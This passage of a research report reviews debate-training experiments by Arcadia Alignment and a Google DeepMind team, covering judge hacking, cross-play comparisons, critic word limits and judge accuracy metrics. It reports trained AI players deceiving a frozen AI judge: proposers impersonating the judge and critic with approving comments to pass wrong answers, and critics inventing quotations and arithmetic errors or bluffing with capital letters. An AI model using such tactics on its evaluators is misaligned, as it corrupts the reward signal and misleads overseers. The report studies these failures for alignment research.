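With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10, and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore simulates more training. The critic first favours the critiques that most lower the judge's score for each solution. The proposer then favours the solutions that score highest after those critiques.

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet got them right sometimes but not often. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles on grids), and miniF2F (mathematical theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean).

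| Questions | Selecting solutions by the judge alone | Effect of adding a critic | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Win rate rises, accuracy falls | Accuracy no longer falls | Accuracy rises further |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy higher | Accuracy rises further |
| Lean proofs | Signs of judge hacking | Less judge hacking | Accuracy falls |

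On the programming problems, the solutions the judge rated highest were correct less often than average. Adding a critic fixed this, even when the critic did not select among its critiques. Letting the critic choose the best of ten critiques did not measurably change the proposer's accuracy on any of the three sets.

Debate did better on the programming problems and the grid puzzles even when the team gave a lone proposer as much additional thinking as the longest debates used, so extra text was not the whole reason for the gains. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

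Optimising the critic may have a small benefit that these results cannot reveal, because the confidence intervals are too wide. The team calculated the intervals by resampling the questions, solutions and critiques. The intervals get wider as selection gets stronger, since the result then depends on a few extreme critiques. A follow-up analysis of the same data found that the extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over them. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

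The starting critic may also have left little room for improvement. Its instructions forbade it to concede that a solution was right, so it attacked every solution before any optimisation, whereas Wells and colleagues' critic did so only after training. Selection could still improve the critic's evidence, and it seems to have done so on half of the ten programming problems, where stronger critiques more often included an input on which the program failed.

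One of these critiques correctly identified an input on which the proposed solution fails, but miscalculated the answer for that input. The problem concerns a random walk on a tree, and the proposed solution is a formula. For a walker who starts in the middle of a row of three points and has to visit both ends, the formula gives 6 steps. The winning critique gives the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the solution was right fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes 4 more on average. A weaker critique of the same solution tried the same input, got 6, and wrongly concluded that the formula had passed.

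### Why selection from a fixed pool misses cycles and learned tricks

Arcadia Alignment's calculation can't show cycling because it doesn't model change over time. The critic responds to the solution it is given, the proposer anticipates that response, and the calculation gives one result for each setting of the two players. In training, players respond to each other with a delay, as in the two-trick game, and they can forget skills that a fixed pool would keep.

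The pool also contains only what the untrained model would write. Suppose one in 1,000 of that model's critiques opens with a phrase that reliably makes the judge suspicious. A pool of 50 critiques has about a 5% chance of including the phrase. If training raised the odds of the phrase by 10% at every step, about half of all critiques would open with it after 72 steps.

Training also favours tactics that work on every question, such as a harsh tone. Every problem in a training batch can reinforce that tone, even if it does less damage each time than a critique that exposes a specific flaw in one solution. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so it will often prefer the specific critique, which is of no use on the next question. Wells and colleagues' critic learned this kind of all-purpose tactic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot study learning across questions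 and might therefore miss universal judge hacking, and it plans to compare its predictions with full training runs.

The selection results still bear on the control that Wells and colleagues did not run, a frozen critic. If a critic that never learns can supply most of the benefit, freezing the critic might have kept much of the proposer's gain and avoided the spurious critiques. Wells and colleagues mention early evidence from Arcadia that a frozen critic may do better than a trained one in settings like theirs. But a frozen critic cannot adapt, so a proposer trained for long enough could learn to write errors that the critic never catches.

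## Google DeepMind's debate run of August 2026 and what followed

In the run by Wells and colleagues, a trained critic gradually reduced the judge's accuracy. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a debate run in which the judge kept much more of its accuracy after they limited how much the critic could write. They also used a cross-play comparison to find when the players stopped improving.

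### How the run worked

The DeepMind researchers wanted to reduce judge hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model supplies the reward. They trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The frozen judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The math problems came from a private set similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and were split evenly between training and validation. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

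In the baseline, a lone proposer wrote solutions for the judge. In the main form of debate, the critic read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided. Both players could reason in private before writing. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a right answer with a flawed argument was supposed to win. The researchers also trained another proposer on the reference answers to set a ceiling for comparison. The main runs used those answers only for measurement.

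The judge voted eight times on each debate. If a share r of the votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. For a solution that the judge accepts 75% of the time, averaging eight votes reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 0.43 to 0.15, but it cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time.

For each problem, the training program picked one turn of the debate at random. It generated any earlier turns once, then sampled several versions of the chosen turn and played each to the end. The model learned from the judge's verdicts on the resulting debates. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and half the critic. Kenton and colleagues quartered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to keep two-player training stable.

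### How they measured the judge

Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the sign of reward hacking. The MCC is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects, and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

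A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. The table gives three invented examples, each with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 10 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 74 | 21 | 78% | 0.29 |
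| Hacked by the critic | 40 | 1 | 64% | 0.43 |

For the first row, the calculation is (70 × 15 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 75 × 25 × 20) = 1,000 / 1,732 = 0.58.

The proposer's hacking lowers the judge's accuracy by only 7 points but halves the MCC. The critic's hacking lowers accuracy by 21 points and the MCC by a quarter. The MCC is positive exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, so its sign shows whether the proposer's reward still favours right answers, which accuracy does not show.

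### Higher accuracy that lasted longer

In the baseline, reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on the validation problems soon peaked and then declined. In debate, reward rose less and the MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy reached a higher peak than in the baseline about 40% of the way through training and stayed near it.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
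|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise the gain as the share of the gap between the judge-only and true-answer runs that debate closed:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 45%

They consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy stayed high. On a task without reference answers, a developer could not see when accuracy peaks, and so could not stop the baseline at its best checkpoint.

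The researchers also put a 99.87% probability on debate having the higher peak. They calculated this by pooling the validation answers from around each run's peak and treating every answer as independent. They warn that this makes the figure overconfident, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. With independent answers, the difference is about three standard errors. If the correlation cut the effective number of answers to a quarter, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors and the probability about 93%.

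Pooling also hides differences between runs. The three baseline runs differed only in their seeds, but three of the debate runs used different word limits and the fourth used a different critic prompt. Kenton and colleagues checked that all four had similar dynamics and peaks, which makes pooling reasonable. Even so, with only seven runs, a result in which every debate run peaked above every baseline run would come up by chance once in 35 times.

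The 45% figure is less certain than the gain, partly because it depends on a single run with true answers. Debate would have closed 66% of the gap if that run's peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 23% if debate's own peak were at the lower end of its interval. The way the researchers chose the peaks may also favour debate slightly, because the highest point of a noisy curve tends to be a lucky one, and a lucky point is more likely on a long plateau than on a brief peak.

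### Could slower learning explain it?

Debate used a lower learning rate than the baseline, which complicates the comparison. If a model changes in proportion to its learning rate, a full debate run changes it about as much as the first quarter of an equally long baseline run. Some judge hacking may therefore have been absent from debate only because the proposer had not had time to learn it.

Slower learning probably does not explain the whole difference. By 30% of the way through the baseline, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and Kenton and colleagues did not see the same hacking behaviours even late in debate training. A baseline that learned more slowly should also reach roughly the same peak, unless smaller updates are better in themselves. Repeating the baseline at the reduced learning rate would settle this, but the researchers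 report no such run. They could also remove the difference in speed from the comparison by plotting accuracy against reward instead of training steps.

### What the proposer learned to do

One baseline solution shows how the impersonation worked. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time, in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

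The proposer correctly reasoned that any of the 128 subsets of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile. But it assumed that letter 9 would come next, when it might already have been typed or might be typed after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over the subsets gives 704 orders. The proposer answered 128, then wrote several approving comments in the voices of the critic and the judge, such as "Logic is clean" and "Easy win". The real judge accepted the answer. Over the baseline run, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

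In debate, the critic could stop an error like this. About 65% of the way through one run, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It answered about 15.86, but the correct value is about 15.97. The proposer had assumed that a certain sum could reach a lower bound. The critic correctly pointed out that no positive numbers make the sum equal that bound, and the judge rejected the solution. Without the critic's help, a judge could easily miss a mistake that changes the answer by less than 1%.

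Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to persuade carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When reward was based on true answers, it was much higher on training problems than on validation problems, a difference that shrank considerably with a judge. In a further experiment with a fifth of the training problems, the baseline's reward on those problems rose faster, but its validation accuracy was worse. The researchers suggest that a flaw in the judge may work on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps only with some. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could be enough to teach a model to fool it generally.

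### What the cross-play comparison shows

A steady win rate could not show whether the players had settled, so Kenton and colleagues matched players from different checkpoints of the run with 100-word critiques. Each player faced opponents from its own checkpoint, from 5% of training earlier, and from 5% later.

When the critic was held fixed, later proposers won more often than earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training. After that, the pattern became inconsistent. When the proposer was held fixed, later critics did better than earlier ones for roughly the first 25% of training, and then that pattern faded too. The researchers conclude that both players may have stopped improving, which fits with accuracy levelling off around 40% of the way through training. They saw no clear cycling.

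The two-trick game from the start of this report shows what cycling would look like in a comparison this narrow. Suppose the attacker and verifier circle the equilibrium at a constant distance d, and turn through an angle φ in 5% of training. Averaged over a whole cycle, an attacker's chance of beating the verifier from 5% of training earlier is

1/2 + d² sin φ

The attacker usually has an advantage because it has just adapted to the verifier it faces. The verifier has the same advantage over slightly earlier attackers. A slow cycle therefore looks like endless progress when each player is tested only against opponents from nearby points in training. The table gives this advantage in percentage points.

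| Length of one cycle | Angle covered in 5% of training | Edge if players swing between 30% and 70% | Edge if players swing between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of training | 18° | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Half of training | 36° | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| A fifth of training | 90° | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| A tenth of training | 180° | 0 | 0 |
| A twentieth of training | 360° | 0 | 0 |

If debate behaves even roughly like this, the lack of consistent gains after 40% is evidence against large cycles that last between a fifth of training and the whole run. A smaller or slower cycle would give an edge of only a point or two, which noise could hide. Very fast cycles would leave no average edge, though a comparison at a different spacing could reveal them.

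The early gains are harder to interpret because a cycle would also produce them. The proposer's accuracy on validation problems rose during the same period, which is independent evidence that it really improved, but there is no similar evidence for the critic. Late critics may have forgotten how to attack early solutions, and comparing neighbouring checkpoints would not reveal this.

Pairing critics and proposers from distant checkpoints would test this. With 20 checkpoints there are 400 possible pairings, and Kenton and colleagues would have covered only 58 by pairing each checkpoint with itself and its neighbours. Running the rest would take some computing time but no new training. Their comparison also comes from a single run, whose critics could be paired with proposers from the other debate runs.

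A full table would still not show how well a newly trained attacker could do. A critic trained from scratch against the frozen late proposer might find a line of attack that the original critic missed. A new proposer trained against the frozen judge and late critic might find wrong answers that the critic fails to expose and the judge accepts. If neither gained anything after serious effort, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

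An experiment with reference answers suggests that the critic's early plateau did not come from a lack of mathematical ability. Kenton and colleagues froze a proposer and trained only the critic. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Either problem could also have stopped the critic from improving in the main run while better critiques were still possible.

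### The critic's takeover and the word limit

The stable results depend on a limit that the researchers added after earlier runs failed. Without the limit, the critic's messages grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Accuracy also collapsed in these runs, according to the post that accompanies the paper. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic can adapt its attack to the proposer's solution, but the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

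A proposer that loses every debate has nothing to learn from, which would explain a stall in accuracy but not a fall. The few solutions that still won may have won for reasons unrelated to correctness, and training would then have moved the proposer towards similar solutions.

Kenton and colleagues tried limiting the critic's visible critique to 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further it went over. The critic could still reason privately at length. Accuracy stayed stable at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The researchers did not test longer limits, so nobody knows at what length the critic would dominate consistently.

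The researchers think that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint because it applies equally to bluster and to a careful explanation of a subtle error. The plateau was also reached with the limit in place, and play might not stay settled without it.

Developers could notice a complete takeover without reference answers, because the critic would win nearly every time. A smaller shift would be harder to spot. If the judge rejected a few more right answers each week, the critic's win rate would look about the same as if the critic were finding more real mistakes.

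### An accurate proposer and a dishonest critic

Under its default instructions, the critic was an "Honest Broker" that was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely conceded by the end. Under a second version, it was supposed to argue against every solution. The critic's behaviour ended up the same with either version.

The trained critic did point out skipped steps and unjustified claims. It also objected to trivial ambiguities in problem wording, and these objections occasionally won it some of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In one late debate, the proposer correctly found that a problem about logarithms had two solutions, 64 and 1/4. The critic objected that the proposer had not proved these were the only ones. The judge worked through the algebra, found the proof complete, and accepted the answer.

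Kenton and colleagues consider some dishonesty in the critic acceptable. In deployment they would keep only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's job is to test that answer as hard as possible. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They admit that the trained critic fell short of this ideal, as it used capital letters and demanded that the judge recognise a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

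This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to train proposers. But Irving and colleagues hoped that honest play would be the winning strategy for both sides, and this run does not support that for the critic. The critic drifted towards dishonesty, much as the one in Wells and colleagues' run did. The main difference is that DeepMind's judge usually detected the dishonesty.

Sharing weights with a critic may also have held the proposer back. Kenton and colleagues mention that the two roles could interfere with each other's learning. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory needed.

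### Weaker judges and a chance to reply

To test a less capable judge, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debate. The researchers compared the baseline, the two-turn debate, and a three-turn debate in which the proposer could answer the critique.

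The judge stayed most accurate with the three-turn debate, followed by the two-turn debate and then the baseline. Accuracy on the validation problems followed the same order. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as high as with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage.

The proposer's solution turn also got a smaller share of the training in the longer debate, because the program chose among three turns instead of two, so some of the extra stability may again come from slower learning. The gain is still interesting because Elasky and colleagues found, in debates run without training any models, that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing rebuttals changed little, though they cautioned that rebuttals might still be useful in training. A proposer that can answer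 false accusations may limit what the critic gains by making them, and this benefit would build up only as the critic learned.

In the two-turn debate with the weakened judge, the critic still relied mainly on bluffs, even though the proposer could rebut them. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer got the last word, it used similar tactics, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the better judgments "a tentative positive update" for longer debates, but acknowledge that neither player's later turns were what they had hoped for.

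They also report that the judge's MCC fell at about the same rate in the three-turn debate with the weakened judge as in the two-turn debate with the ordinary judge, though it started lower. Debate in the main run had therefore slowed the judge's decline without stopping it, even though validation accuracy had levelled off. A longer run would be needed to find out whether accuracy eventually fell too, as it did in the baseline.

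### Telling the players to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. At first its accuracy was very low, and it made unexplained leaps in its reasoning and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to answer wrongly. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy rose to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions. This happened in both the baseline and debate, but debate again kept the judge more accurate and reached a higher peak.

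With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. As in Wells and colleagues' run, the proposer learned despite the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

The researchers describe prompted deception as a relatively mild test. The model could already solve many of the problems, and solving them was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. A model that had learned to deceive through earlier training might be much harder to change.

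### Does the critic need to learn?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer "is essential". An earlier best-of-N experiment by Arcadia Alignment seems to suggest otherwise. Adding a fixed critic helped, but selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy.

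| | DeepMind's frozen-critic runs | Arcadia's best-of-N experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How the proposer improves | Reinforcement learning | Selection from 50 existing solutions |
| Critic | A frozen model, instructions not specified | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told never to concede |
| Problems | Competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles and Lean proofs |
| Evidence reported | A short statement, without curves | Accuracy with confidence intervals |

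The two results are compatible if a fixed critic works only until the proposer learns to get around it. Choosing the best of n outputs puts limited pressure on the critic, because it can shift the model's distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 2.0 for the best of 20. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only after the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one.

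If this is right, accuracy with a frozen critic should rise at first and then fall. DeepMind's accuracy curves for those runs would show whether it did, but the paper does not include them.

Another possible explanation is the critic's instructions. DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training, when it still followed its "Honest Broker" instructions. A frozen critic with the same instructions would have kept conceding. Each time it endorsed a wrong solution, the judge would have had an extra reason to accept that solution, so a frozen critic could be worse than none. Arcadia's critic could not do this because its instructions did not allow it to concede. Testing a frozen and a trained critic under both kinds of instruction, four runs in all, would separate the two explanations.

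Some other differences matter less. Arcadia's main judge answered with a single word, whereas DeepMind's reasoned first. But Arcadia's conclusion about optimising the critic stayed the same when its judge reasoned and voted eight times on the programming problems. It also held for 30 randomly chosen questions that the proposer sometimes got right. However, Arcadia's critics had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious. More selection may therefore have helped less than it would have with critics that could think before writing.

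For now, the DeepMind result is more relevant to long training runs because it comes from actual training, although the Arcadia result has been published in more detail. Neither is strong enough to show that a critic must always learn or that it never needs to.

Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce judge hacking without a critic. In one version, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The proposer learned to hack this judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In another version, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner. These failures make it less likely that any change to the baseline would have worked as well as debate.

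### Work published since August 2026

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported another self-play run with frozen judges. It examined how well debate training removes the debaters' existing unwanted behaviour.

In October, Carro and colleagues described the DeepMind run as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, and added that preventing players from exploiting the judge remains an open problem. Their own experiments, which involved no training, suggest caution about generalising from one judge. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. DeepMind's results all come from a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is from the same model family as the players.

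A panel of different judges could replace the eight votes from one judge. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven and found that weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 46% to 65%. With language models as judges, none of their methods for combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. Panels might still help against a player that has learned to exploit one particular judge, but these experiments did not test that.

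The DeepMind team plans to reduce hacking in the later turns and to move on to tasks without clear-cut answers. To measure progress on those tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. This measure may be unreliable, because the trained model in Zhou's experiment also fooled a larger held-out judge.
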